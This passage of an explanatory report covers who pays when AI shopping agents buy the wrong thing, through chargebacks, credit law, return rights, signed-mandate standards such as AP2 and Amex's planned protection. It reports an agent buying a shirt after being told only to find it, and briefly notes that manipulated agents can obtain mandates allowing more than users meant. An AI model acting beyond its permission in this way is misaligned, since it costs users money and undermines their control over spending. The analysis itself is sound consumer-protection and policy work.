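Whether the user can recover an overcharge also depends on the price recorded in the order. If the confirmation shows $80 and the shop charges $104, the user can dispute the extra $24, since Visa's *Dispute resolution* says that a dispute can reverse part of a payment. Forte's *Visa updates and clarifications to dispute rules language* says that the issuer has to supply a receipt with the correct amount. But if the price rose to $104 at checkout and the agent accepted it, the receipt will also show $104. The user could still argue that the shop misrepresented its price, but would need a copy of the original listing. This would be much easier if the agent saved the product page before paying.

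If a user asks an agent for "a good coffee maker" and it buys a $90 espresso machine, the user has almost no grounds to dispute the charge, because the shop delivered what it listed. The user could dispute it if the machine leaked, but not because they prefer filter coffee.

For the running shoes, the user should check the order confirmation first, because the shoes and the instruction are the same whether the shop or the agent made the mistake. If the confirmation shows size 10, the shop made the mistake and the user has a ground for dispute. If it shows size 9, the agent made the mistake and the user probably has none.

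FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price. If the seller advertised that filter at that price, the agent, not the seller, made both mistakes.

An agent can follow every instruction and still buy something useless. Goodwin describes a flight booking that meets all the user's criteria but leaves only one hour between flights for the passenger to clear customs and recheck bags. The airline will operate both flights as sold. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* points out that none of the published evidence categories covers whether the purchase was what the user meant.

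Chargebacks work best when the lamp never arrives. To contest the chargeback, the shop needs proof of delivery, which it shouldn't have if it never sent anything. If it sends a broken lamp to obtain a delivery record, the user can claim that the product is defective. Defective goods were the most costly kind of supplier fraud in *E-Commerce Bench*. The user still has to open the parcel and complain in time, which is easier to forget when software placed the order.

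### Legal claims against the card issuer

Under Regulation Z, US credit card users can also dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed, even if the card network's own dispute grounds don't cover it. The issuer must receive written notice within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the charge. It then has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve the dispute. The user can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

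This clearly covers the missing lamp. It would also cover the shop sending size 9 shoes when the order said size 10, because "as agreed" includes delivering the right item. It would not cover the agent ordering size 9 by mistake, because the shop would then have delivered as agreed.

The words "not accepted" may help the user more. Goodwin thinks they leave a credit card user more room to back out of an agent's purchase than a debit card user has. State law determines whether a buyer has accepted goods. Someone who wears the shoes for a week has almost certainly accepted them, while someone who promptly refuses the parcel has a better argument that they did not. But refusing goods that match the order may break the contract, and the shop could claim its loss from the user.

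Goodwin also warns sellers that users who dislike an agent's choice have an incentive to call it a failure of delivery or acceptance. The issuer has to credit the account if a reasonable investigation supports the claim. An order confirmation for size 9 should defeat a complaint that the shop sent the wrong size, but it is little evidence of whether the user accepted the shoes. A claim based on non-acceptance is less certain than one based on the network's dispute grounds, so the user can't rely on it.

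Regulation E provides no equivalent claim for debit cards. It covers errors in the payment itself, such as an unauthorized transfer or an incorrect amount, so a debit card user whose lamp never arrives relies mainly on the card network's rules.

In the UK, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act 1974 makes a credit card issuer jointly liable with the seller for a breach of contract or a misrepresentation. The item must cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000, so £80 shoes wouldn't qualify, even as part of a larger order. The claim covers the full price even if the buyer paid only a deposit by credit card, and it can include other losses the breach caused. Unlike a chargeback, a Section 75 claim is a legal right and isn't subject to the 120-day limit.

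Section 75 still requires the seller to have done something wrong. If an agent orders a £180 pair of shoes in the wrong size, the price is high enough to qualify, but the shop hasn't broken the contract.

Agent wallets could also put Section 75 protection at risk, because it normally requires a direct link between the card issuer, the cardholder and the seller. A wallet that charges the user's credit card and then pays the shop with a different card might break that link, depending on how the companies have arranged the payments. A user who wants this protection for an expensive purchase should find out who pays the shop.

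### What the networks require for agent purchases

Visa has written rules for agent purchases but has not added a new ground for disputing them. The rules in force in April 2026 require agent purchases to use Visa Intelligent Commerce's identity checks and token, according to FBT Gibbons. Goodwin adds that companies whose agents can pay must enforce limits that match the user's instruction and keep records of each transaction.

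At the time, Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents, and the company instead set requirements through products such as Agent Pay. Its other rules distinguish between a purchase the cardholder makes and a later charge the seller makes with a stored card. FBT Gibbons points out that an agent's purchase fits neither description well, since the user may have given the instruction weeks earlier and may never have dealt with the seller.

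These rules may prevent some bad purchases, but they don't give the user new grounds for reversing one. According to TinyFish, the public dispute guides of Visa and Mastercard have no code for agent purchases, no field for what the user told the agent, and no evidence category for how the agent interpreted it.

Visa's rule on cardholder responsibility treats an agent's purchase as if the cardholder had started it. Read literally, this shouldn't weaken a claim about the missing lamp, which a person who bought it by hand could also dispute, but it does weaken a claim about the shoes, because a person who clicked on size 9 by mistake would have no ground for a dispute.

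Visa also requires companies to keep order confirmations for 120 days. The confirmation shows what the agent ordered, so it would help the shop in a dispute over the shoes. But the period is rather short. If it runs from the day of the order, the company could delete the record of the March 1 lamp purchase after June 29, while the user has until July 8 to complain and the acquirer then gets another 30 days to respond. The gap would be much larger for a trip booked a year ahead.

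*Chargebacks in agentic commerce* (Scavetta, 2025), a guide by the payment company Checkout.com, advises sellers to keep records of the items, prices, delivery times and timestamps, as well as the agent's identity if they can see it. Sellers want these records to win disputes, but the same records could help a user show that the shop sent the wrong item.

A frustrated user might claim fraud by telling the issuer that they never made the purchase. That would be misleading if they sent an agent shopping, and the shop may be able to defeat the claim. Under a Visa procedure called Compelling Evidence 3.0, the shop must find two earlier purchases by the same cardholder, made 120 to 365 days before the disputed one, that nobody disputed or reported as fraud. All three purchases must share at least two of these details: the customer account, the delivery address, the device and the IP address, which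 identifies an internet connection. At least one of the shared details must be the device or the IP address.

That test works reasonably well for people who shop from the same phone or laptop. An agent that runs in a data center may use a different device and connection from the user's earlier purchases. The shop could lose this defense even though the goods went to the same customer at the same address. If the agent made the earlier purchases too, the details may match. The outcome could depend on where the software runs, regardless of whether the user wanted the shoes.

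These gaps already affect real sales. Visa (2026) announced on July 2 that agents had made purchases from independent sellers in Europe. TinyFish names the travel company lastminute.com among the sellers and reports that more than 30 card issuers took part.

### Returns and the right to cancel

If the shop accepts returns, the user can send back the size 9 shoes or the espresso machine for a refund without proving that anyone made a mistake. Nobody has to work out what the instruction meant or whether the agent or the user was at fault. Returns are therefore the most useful remedy for the two test cases that chargebacks handle worst.

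US federal law gives no general right to return an online purchase, so the user mostly depends on the shop's return policy. Since the agent may be the only one to see that policy, Goodwin advises sellers to make sure the terms reach the user before the agent completes the purchase.

A return can also create grounds for a dispute where none existed. If the shop accepts the shoes back, confirms an $80 refund and never pays it, the user can file a dispute for a credit that the seller did not process. The agent's original mistake no longer matters because the dispute is about the missing refund.

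Consumers in the EU and UK can cancel most online purchases from a business within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods, the period starts when the buyer receives them. The EU right comes from the Consumer Rights Directive, and the UK right from the Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013. Neither makes an exception for an order that software placed on the consumer's behalf.

To cancel, the buyer tells the seller within the 14 days and then has another 14 days to send the goods back. The seller refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, but can wait until it has the goods or proof that the buyer sent them. The buyer usually pays the return postage. If the shoes cost £80 plus £5 for delivery, and the return costs £4, the user gets £85 back and the agent's mistake costs £4.

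The buyer can try on the shoes at home, as they would in a shop. If they go for a run in them, the seller can deduct the loss in value from the refund. If the seller doesn't tell the buyer about the right to cancel, the buyer gets up to 12 more months to do so. Since June 19, 2026, EU rules have required online sellers to provide a clearly marked way to cancel on their websites.

Because the deadline is short, a user who spends three weeks on a hopeless chargeback may lose the right to cancel. If the product matches the order, it makes sense to start a return first and file a chargeback only if the refund never comes. Cancelling before the shop ships anything is better still. Scavetta recommends that sellers put a cancellation link in the confirmation email so that customers can correct an unintended purchase without a dispute.

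The 14-day right has exceptions, and several cover things that people are likely to ask an agent to buy:

- **Travel and events on a set date.** The right doesn't apply to flights, hotel rooms, car rentals or concert tickets for a particular date.
- **Personalized goods.** A shop doesn't have to take back shoes with the user's name on them or a table made to the user's measurements.
- **Food and other goods that spoil quickly.** The eggs that Operator bought for Geoffrey Fowler would fall into this group.
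- **Sealed goods that the buyer has opened.** This covers products that the seller can't take back for health or hygiene reasons, as well as sealed music, films and software.
- **Downloads and streaming.** The buyer loses the right once the download or stream starts, if they agreed to this beforehand.

The right also applies only to consumers who buy from businesses. A company whose agent orders the wrong office chairs can't use it, and neither can a consumer whose agent buys a used bicycle from a private seller.

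Travel mistakes cause the most difficulty because the sums are large and other remedies often fail too. The flight with the one-hour connection matches its description, so the passenger has no obvious grounds for a dispute, and the 14-day right doesn't apply. Under US rules, an airline must either let customers cancel within 24 hours for a full refund or hold the fare for 24 hours without payment, but only for flights booked directly with the airline at least seven days before departure. A passenger who first looks at the itinerary a week after booking depends on the terms of the ticket.

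The user can reduce this risk by telling the agent to book only refundable rooms and fares, though these often cost more. Goodwin raises the possibility of making users review and accept the seller's terms before each purchase. It expects this to reduce disputes but make the agent less attractive.

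## Can a signed record of instructions settle a dispute?

Suppose two customers each dispute an $80 charge for running shoes in size 9. One had asked an agent for size 10, but it ordered the wrong size. The other had asked for size 9 and no longer wants the shoes. Both tell the bank that the agent made a mistake. The bank sees the same seller, amount and time for both charges, and the seller can answer both disputes with an order confirmation for size 9.

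The two customers differ only in what they told the agent to buy, and the bank doesn't have those instructions. A customer can send a screenshot of the chat, but the bank can't easily check that it is genuine and complete. If the bank accepted every such claim, anyone could get rid of an unwanted purchase by blaming the agent, but if it rejected them all, the customer who asked for size 10 would pay for the agent's error.

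Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's company has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but they don't link the charge to the task. Google, Mastercard and Visa have each developed a way to record what the user told the agent.

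### How Google's protocol records a purchase

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, is an open standard that records the user's permission in signed mandates. A digital signature shows which key signed a record and whether the record has changed since. The current version of AP2, 0.2, came out in April 2026, as Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond the Mandate*.

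Older descriptions of AP2 refer to Intent Mandates and Cart Mandates. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the current version has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate for how it pays. Either can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, covering one particular purchase.

| Mandate | Who receives it | Conditions an open mandate can set | What a closed mandate contains |
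|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | The shop | Permitted shops; acceptable products and their quantities | The checkout record signed by the shop, and a code calculated from it |
| Payment | The wallet or other provider of the payment credential, the shop's payment processor and sometimes the card network | Price range, total budget, frequency, dates, permitted sellers and payment methods | The same code, the seller, the amount and the payment method |

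If the user is present, a purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a checkout record that lists the items and prices.
2. The agent prepares both mandates, and an approval screen shows them to the user. AP2 doesn't allow an AI model to run this screen.
3. The user approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs both mandates.
4. The wallet checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
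5. The shop checks that the Checkout Mandate matches the checkout it signed, then starts the payment. The shop and its payment processor each return a signed receipt.

The code in both mandates is a hash, a short string that software calculates from the signed checkout. If someone changes the shoe size in the checkout, the hash no longer matches. An ordinary card payment isn't tied to the contents of the basket in this way. AP2 also improves on Link's approval screen, which relies on the agent's description of the purchase. With AP2, the size would come from the shop's signed record, so the user should be able to see that the basket contains size 9.

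If the user won't be present for the purchase, the agent must repeat back what it thinks the user wants. The user then approves open mandates on the same kind of screen. These mandates name the agent's cryptographic key, so no other agent can use them, and AP2 recommends that they expire as soon as the task allows. In the documentation's example, a purchase of limited-edition sneakers, the mandates last one hour.

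Later, the agent fills a basket and signs the closed mandates with its own key. The shop checks the basket against the conditions in the open Checkout Mandate, and the wallet checks the payment against the open Payment Mandate. Ordinary code, not an AI model, has to make these checks. If the shop's software doesn't recognize a condition, the check fails. The shop can then ask the user to come back and approve the actual basket.

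This would probably have prevented the shirt purchase. The user never gave permission to buy, so the agent would have had no mandate, and a shop that follows AP2 must not complete an order without one. At any other shop, the agent could still have used the saved card.

### "Trail shoes, size 9, under $120, returnable"

If a user gives an agent this instruction and goes to bed, the agent has to turn the words into conditions that the shop and the wallet can check.

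| Term | How AP2 can express it | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Under $120 | A maximum payment of $119.99 | Whether the payment is within the limit |
| Size 9 | A list of acceptable product identifiers | Whether the product is on the list, provided each size has its own identifier |
| Trail shoes | The same list | Whether the product is on the list, but not whether it is a trail shoe |
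| Returnable | No built-in condition | Nothing, unless a developer adds a condition that the shop's software recognizes |

Even the price is slightly ambiguous. The maximum applies to the whole payment, so a $115 pair of shoes with $8 delivery would fail, although the user may have meant the limit to cover only the shoes.

The product list has to exist before the user signs, so someone, normally the agent, must first decide which products are size 9 trail shoes. If the agent puts a road shoe on the list, the shop's software will accept it. If a better trail shoe comes on sale overnight, the agent can't buy it without a new approval.

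The user may not be able to spot a wrong size on the list either. In AP2's sneaker example, the identifier contains "womens_9", but the title in the open mandate is just "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold", so an approval screen that showed only titles would leave out the size.

"Returnable" causes the most trouble. The signed checkout in AP2's example includes "30-day returns" only as plain text, and none of the built-in conditions refers to it. A developer could add a condition, such as free returns for at least 14 days, but shops that don't support it would have to reject the purchase or bring the user back to approve it.

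The condition would also have to be detailed. *Get In, Decide, Prove* gives the example of a policy that allows returns within 30 days but adds that exceptions apply. Software can read this policy and still be unable to determine whether the buyer can return a particular pair. The study treats a return policy as clear only if it specifies the deadline, fee, exceptions and refund method.

### If the agent buys a final-sale pair

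Now suppose the agent leaves "returnable" out of the mandate, and the user approves it without noticing. Overnight, the agent buys a $110 pair of trail shoes in size 9 that the shop sells as final sale. The purchase passes every check. When the user complains the next morning, each party can prove something different:

- **The shop** can prove that the open mandate allowed this product. If its signed checkout includes the words "final sale", it can also prove that it disclosed the terms before the agent paid.
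- **The wallet** can prove that the payment went to a permitted seller and stayed under the limit. The Payment Mandate doesn't list the items or the return policy, so a bank that wants to see them needs the Checkout Mandate from the shop or the agent. AP2 doesn't yet have an automatic way to request it.
- **The agent's company** can prove which conditions the user approved. It may also have the chat, but the chat would show that its own agent dropped a condition, so the company has little reason to volunteer it.
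- **The user** can prove that they asked for returnable shoes only if they can get a reliable copy of the chat. Neither mandate has a standard field for the user's original words.

The signed record helps the shop most in this dispute. It would hurt the user more if they had been present, because they would have approved the final checkout themselves, perhaps with "final sale" on the screen.

A mandate can help the user in other disputes. If it lists only size 9 products and the shop accepts an order for size 10, the shop failed to make a check that AP2 requires. If the shop accepts the right order but sends the wrong size, a signed checkout is harder for the shop to deny than an order confirmation.

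Mandates would also help with the two customers who received size 9 running shoes. If the customer who asked for size 10 has a mandate that lists only size 10 products, the shop should refuse the order for size 9. But if the agent wrote size 9 into the mandate and the customer approved it, the bank would again have identical records for both customers.

### Verifiable Intent and Visa's instruction data

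Mastercard developed its own record, Verifiable Intent, with Google. The website Legal Context Protocol describes it as a credential with up to three layers. In the first, which lasts about a year, the card issuer confirms that the consumer is connected to the card. The second contains the user's signed instruction, including limits such as an amount.

The third layer exists only when the agent acts alone. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Verifiable Intent*, the user can review and confirm the final purchase, and the agent then only passes the record on. Alternatively, the user can set limits and let the agent choose the products and create the checkout, which the agent records in the third layer. This closely resembles AP2's division into closed and open mandates.

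Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, considers AP2 and Verifiable Intent complementary. He says AP2 standardizes how people define and communicate consent, while Verifiable Intent standardizes how others verify that consent as evidence. The issuer's role in Verifiable Intent could matter in a dispute, because the bank would be looking at a credential it had signed itself.

Mastercard says Verifiable Intent also gives each party only the information it needs to verify permission or resolve a dispute, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. AP2 does something similar. The shop that sells a $90 pair of trail shoes doesn't need to know that the user would have paid up to $119.99. But there may be no single company with the whole record, so somebody has to put it together when a purchase goes wrong.

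Visa itself collects the instructions and checks an agent's requests for payment credentials against them. The agent sends each instruction encrypted, and the data can be up to 512,000 bytes, enough for far more than a price and a seller's name. But Visa's introductory guide for developers doesn't list the details an instruction must include, so it isn't clear whether "size 9" or "returnable" would be among them.

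Visa's approach has one practical advantage. Visa makes the final decision in disputes on its network, and it would already have the instruction. With AP2, Visa would have to get the Checkout Mandate from the shop or the agent.

This evidence is of limited use without a rule about what it proves. AP2's documentation suggests that a card network could compare the signed mandate with the details of a dispute. However, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* leaves others to decide how to use the mandates in a dispute, how long to keep them and how to retrieve them. Verifiable Intent also leaves out dispute resolution, and Visa's guide doesn't explain how a bank would use the instruction. A bank could therefore receive a complete set of signed records and still find no dispute ground that covers the wrong shoes.

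Some of this may change as the standards develop. Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group writing specifications for agent payments. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has published a draft framework for agents' card payments and asked for feedback. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework would let the companies involved in a card payment find out what the consumer authorized.

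### A valid signature on a bad interpretation

A signature can prove that the user permitted a purchase on certain terms, but not that the agent understood the user when it wrote those terms. AP2's documentation therefore overstates what signed proof of intent can do when it describes it as "directly addressing the risk of agent error or hallucination".

In its May 2026 report *Encoding trust*, Mastercard asks who is liable if an agent keeps to the formal terms of a mandate but does something the user didn't believe they had authorized. It names the issuer, the seller, the platform and the agent's company as candidates, but doesn't choose between them.

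The best defense of signed mandates is that the user sees the terms before approving them. This seems convincing for one pair of shoes at one price, at least if the screen shows the size, but less so for a weekly grocery order, where the user might have to check forty products and all the acceptable substitutes. The user could approve broader terms, but that gives the agent more room to choose badly. Reading a mandate detailed enough to rule out most mistakes takes about as much work as approving the purchase.

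Some instructions are also hard to turn into conditions. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. Software can count the tickets and add up the price, but "close" depends on the venue and the user. American Express excludes subjective instructions from its protection for agent errors.

Who signs also matters. AP2 allows the agent's company to sign a mandate on the user's behalf after the user consents on the company's approval screen, provided the company keeps the signing key away from the agent. But if the user later says that the screen never showed the size, the main evidence of consent is a signature by the company whose agent made the mistake. A signature from a wallet run by the user's bank would be more convincing.

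Aviv and colleagues also found that a validly signed mandate can allow more than the user meant if someone has manipulated the agent beforehand.

Keeping the user's original request with the mandate would help. Fortune describes a system in which the agent's company preserves the request, turns it into limits that other companies can enforce, and shows those limits to the user before the agent starts. In the trail shoe dispute, an investigator could then see that the request included "returnable" and the mandate didn't. This would be evidence that the agent's company made the error, but the user would still need a legal claim or a promise from the company to get the money back.

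US law doesn't yet require such a record. A Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the US standards agency, NIST, to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user authorized an agent. According to Fortune, the bill wouldn't expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the retailer's and payment service's records.

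### What did the shop show the agent?

A record of the instruction covers only the user's side. In the trail shoe dispute, the bank may also need to know what return policy the shop's website showed when the agent chose the shoes.

*Get In, Decide, Prove* examined this in September and October 2026, starting with a close look at four large sellers: an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service that ships hardware. For each, the researchers wrote a buyer's instruction with seven criteria, such as the total price, the dates and the cancellation or return terms, and checked whether the website's own statements settled each one. All four websites left a total price or a refund term unclear, so an agent couldn't have confirmed that any of the offers met its instruction.

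One of the airline's pages allowed customers to cancel within 24 hours without penalty, and another made part of the fare nonrefundable. The hotel put its cancellation terms in the reservation confirmation, which the customer presumably gets only after booking.

None of the four sellers provided a signed offer before purchase. The only record of the displayed terms was the agent's own, which proves just that the agent reported seeing them. If the agent misread the return policy, its record may contain the same mistake. A copy saved by an independent witness would be better evidence. In a dispute with the shop, a signed offer would be better still, because the shop couldn't deny making it.

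The researchers also ran an automated test of 330 online stores. The sample instruction was to buy one item for delivery to a New York ZIP code, at no more than 25% above the displayed price, with returns allowed within 14 days. A simple program that fetched the pages could work out the full price at only 18 stores. It couldn't at 178 stores, because tax was unclear at 137 and shipping was unclear at 41. The result was unclear for the other 134, often because the program couldn't read the relevant page.

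In a separate test of 555 sites, neither this kind of program nor an automated browser could read 105 of the home pages (18.9%), although both identified themselves openly. The share was 29% for retailers and 43% for travel companies, though the sample included only 35 travel companies.

These figures probably make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. An AI model that reviewed 192 of the test's verdicts on prices, delivery and returns agreed with only 62%, and in most of the errors the test had failed a store for omitting something its page did state. The study also stopped before checkout, where American shops usually add sales tax. A completed purchase might have produced a signed checkout or at least a confirmation email. The four detailed assessments relied on a single rater, an AI assistant that had helped write the scoring rules. The study also doesn't show that unclear terms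 lead to more disputes.

AP2's signed checkout could fill part of the gap, since it would record the total and might include the return policy. But AP2 itself doesn't specify what the checkout must contain. If the shop only links to its return policy, the signature doesn't preserve the policy's wording on the day of the purchase.

Few shops seem ready to provide a signed record of instructions. AP2 works with the Universal Commerce Protocol, a related standard for orders placed by agents, and only 28 of the 429 sites that the researchers could check (6.5%) had published a profile for it. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they had to build their own.

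## Who pays when the seller delivers exactly what the agent wrongly ordered?

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) argues that the industry has made progress on how agents pay but hasn't settled who pays when they decide badly. In Wagman's example, a family asks an agent to plan a vacation for at most $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's AI agent for a fare without checked bags. The family had permitted the agent to spend the money, and the airline and the hotel will provide exactly what it booked.

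Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and the founder of Integria AI, says that no rule currently determines who bears such a loss. In practice, the family bears it unless somebody else agrees to. A $5,000 spending limit would have allowed every booking. The family probably can't claim that the payments were unauthorized, and it has no grounds for a chargeback unless the airline's agent hid the change to the baggage terms. The EU and UK right to cancel doesn't cover travel on set dates.

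### Amex Agent Purchase Protection

American Express has promised to cover some of these losses. Amex Agent Purchase Protection, announced in April 2026, would reimburse cardholders when an agent's error, not the seller's, leads to a purchase that departs from the user's instructions. Luke Gebb, the company's head of innovation, gave Digital Commerce 360 (2026) the example of a customer who asks for green shoes and gets a nonrefundable red pair. American Express would credit the customer. Gebb said it would also back the seller, who presumably keeps the payment.

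Under the terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the protection covers only US credit cards that the company issues. The agent must be registered with American Express and use its developer kit, so an agent that simply types a card number into a shop's checkout doesn't qualify.

The agent must also send American Express the user's purchase intent, a record of what the user wants to buy, and the user must have authenticated it. An error qualifies for reimbursement if the purchase deviates from this record. As with a signed mandate, the user isn't protected if the record itself is wrong and they approved it without noticing.

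The user also depends on the agent to send the record at all. Gebb has described a future screen in the American Express app that would list each outstanding intent and match purchases to it. This could help users spot a missing record if they look before the agent pays.

Before American Express pays, the user must start a return with the seller if possible. For ordinary shoes, the shop's refund would cover most of the loss, and American Express might owe only the return postage. It would pay the full price mainly for goods that the shop won't take back. The return requirement makes it harder for users to collect a refund and keep the shoes, but it leaves shops with the cost of handling returns that agents caused.

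An accepted claim covers the full transaction and other reasonable charges that the error directly caused. American Express may refuse a claim if the intent was subjective or impossible to verify, and it gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the record contains.

| Purchase | Recorded intent | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| $80 shoes in size 9, returnable | "Running shoes, size 10" | The shop refunds $80, and American Express may cover the return postage |
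| $80 shoes in size 9, final sale | "Running shoes, size 10" | American Express credits $80 |
| $90 espresso machine | "A good coffee maker" | Probably no credit, because "good" is subjective and an espresso machine makes coffee |
| $90 espresso machine | "A filter coffee maker" | The shop refunds $90, or American Express credits it if the shop won't |
| Flights on the wrong weekend | The exact travel dates | American Express credits the fare |
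| Hotel 40 minutes from the beach | "Near the beach" | American Express may refuse |

The family could improve its chances by asking for a hotel within a ten-minute walk of the beach. Wagman suggests another condition, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", which might have prevented the worst of the loss. But users who write more precise instructions do more of the planning themselves.

### Is the protection available yet?

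As of early December 2026, there was no clear sign that American Express's protection had started. In its published terms, the company promises it "in the future" and leaves the full conditions for later. When American Express announced it, the company was still developing its system for registering agents. According to Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026), its framework for checking a customer's intent before an agent pays was still in development in October.

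In November, ChatGPT Wallet became the first product to use the developer kit. Apetrei (2026) reported on December 4, in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders*, that American Express and OpenAI had begun extending it to ChatGPT Plus subscribers. American Express says that purchases through the wallet carry the card's usual benefits and protections. That isn't a promise to cover agent errors, so cardholders can't yet count on such coverage. The company can also change the terms at any time, or suspend purchases by agents altogether.

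The protection might add little to ChatGPT Wallet in its current form, because the user approves the final basket. If the basket shows size 9, American Express could reasonably treat size 9 as the user's intent. The protection would matter more for purchases the user doesn't see in advance. Gebb gives the example of a user who tells an agent to buy a product if its price drops within the next month.

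### User, AI company, seller or issuer?

Visa's product chief, Jack Forestell, said that Visa will ask of an agent's purchase, as of any other, whether the consumer intended to buy and whether the seller processed the purchase correctly, according to Global News' *ChatGPT can now shop and pay on behalf of customers* (2026). He acknowledged that both answers could be yes and yet "something happened in the middle". Visa has concentrated on preventing such errors by changing its tokens and data collection, which leaves open who pays when one still occurs.

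At Sibos, a banking conference, in September, Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller distinguished between agents that help a buyer search and agents authorized to shop and pay by themselves (Daly, *Fed's Waller Eyes Agentic AI Commerce*, 2026). He expects delegated authority to increase the risk of unintended purchases and suggested stronger safeguards. He also asked who is liable if an agent buys the wrong thing (webindia123, *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales*, 2026), but his reported remarks don't answer this.

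There is a reasonable case for making the user bear the loss. The user chooses the agent, saves time by using it and knows best what they want. Bearing the loss also gives them a reason to ask for a filter coffee maker instead of "a good coffee maker", and to pay extra for a refundable fare. But this argument is weak for the size 9 shoes, because the user's instruction was already clear. Users also can't correct the AI model, and the Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents' mistakes could be costly for them. People who expect to bear these losses may refuse to let an agent buy anything unsupervised.

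At The Clearing House's annual conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reports. An AI company can test its agent, make it check the size before it pays and stop it from buying when it is unsure. The best models in *Agent Money Benchmark* passed almost every payment task and the weakest passed fewer than half, which suggests that developers can prevent many errors. The AI company may also be the only business that has the user's original request.

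Such a rule could be expensive for companies that earn little from each purchase. OpenAI takes no cut of ChatGPT Wallet transactions at launch, according to Wagman, so a single ruined vacation could cost it the subscription income from many users. It might respond by raising prices or limiting what its agents can buy. The attorney's rule also wouldn't settle the coffee maker case, since the agent arguably stayed within a vague instruction. If a user runs an open-source agent on their own computer, there may be no company that could be made to pay.

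The case against AI companies would be stronger if they started earning money from sellers. An agent might then choose the distant hotel because the hotel had paid for a better ranking, and the family couldn't see this. Wagman compares this to the conflicts of interest of brokers and financial advisers, which regulators addressed by requiring them to make disclosures and act in the client's best interest.

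Sellers can often undo a mistake more cheaply than anyone else. A shop can put unworn shoes back on the shelf, while the user would have to find a buyer for them. Some sellers also contribute to the mistake, as the airline's agent did when it offered a fare without bags. However, most sellers never see the user's instruction and can't tell that a valid order is wrong, and an airline can't resell a seat after the plane has left. If sellers had to refund every agent error, they would probably raise prices to cover the cost, even for customers who do their own shopping.

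Issuers can spread losses over millions of purchases, and they already have staff who handle disputes. Gebb points out that the other payment technology companies don't "answer the phone" when something goes wrong. When asked what the protection would cost, he said agents will improve and confident customers will bring more transactions (Kubinec, 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments*). American Express is therefore treating the losses partly as a cost of winning business.

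Other issuers may find this harder to afford. American Express acts as issuer, network and acquirer, so it deals directly with both the cardholder and the seller. Suppose an ordinary bank earns 2% of each purchase, or $1.60 on a pair of $80 shoes. One full refund uses up the income from 50 such purchases, so the bank loses money if it refunds more than 2% of orders. If shops take back three-quarters of the wrong orders, the bank covers only the rest and can tolerate an error rate of up to 8%, ignoring its other costs. Agents fail far more often than that in difficult shopping tests, though everyday orders are probably easier.

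Banks have been slow to accept responsibility for these orders. Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan Chase's head of merchant services, said it wasn't clear who would have to fix a purchase that an agent hallucinated, according to TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*.

### Who could prevent the error most cheaply?

Wagman wants a rule in place before anything goes wrong. One option is to charge the loss to whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, which gives that party a reason to prevent errors.

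Suppose an agent places 100,000 shoe orders and gets the size wrong in 1% of them, and each mistake costs $15 in postage and handling. The total loss is $15,000. The users could check every basket, but at 30 seconds each this would take about 833 hours. If their time is worth $20 an hour, they would spend almost $16,700 to avoid a $15,000 loss. The shop can't prevent the errors because it doesn't know which sizes the users want. If the AI company can add a size check for $5,000 that catches 80% of the mistakes, it prevents $12,000 in losses, so in this example the AI company should pay.

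The result depends on the figures. Ten minutes of checking would be well worthwhile for a $5,000 vacation, so the same test might place more of the responsibility on the family. It could also assign responsibility for each part of the trip to a different party. The AI company could have made its agent check the dates, the family could have set a maximum distance from the beach, and the airline could have had its agent state clearly that the new fare excluded bags. Somebody would then have to investigate all three errors, which could cost more than the baggage fee.

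The coffee maker case is also difficult because the user could have prevented the mistake by adding the word "filter", but the agent could have asked about it just as easily. The developer may be better placed than the user to know that people often leave out this detail.

More simply, the issuer could refund the user first and then recover the money from the AI company if its agent caused the error. The user would avoid a dispute with the AI company, which would still have a reason to improve its agent. The issuer would need a contract with the AI company and could make signing one a condition of registering an agent. American Express's published terms cover only what it would owe the cardholder.

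The card industry has used liability to change behavior before. Chip cards are harder to copy than cards with only a magnetic stripe, but they protect a purchase only if the bank issues them and the shop can read them. Under the EMV liability shift, named after the chip-card standard, the party that had not adopted chip technology bore certain losses from counterfeit cards. If a criminal used a copied chip card at a shop that could only swipe cards, the loss fell on the shop's side. Wagman says this created a powerful incentive to upgrade.

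A similar rule for agents could make an AI company pay if it failed to keep a record of the user's instruction, or a shop pay if it accepted an order outside a signed mandate. Both failures are fairly easy to check. The comparison works less well if everybody keeps proper records and the agent still books the wrong hotel, because then nobody lacks the technology that would have decided who pays. A card network can also use its rules to move losses toward the cardholder, as Visa did in October when it made cardholders responsible for what their agents do.

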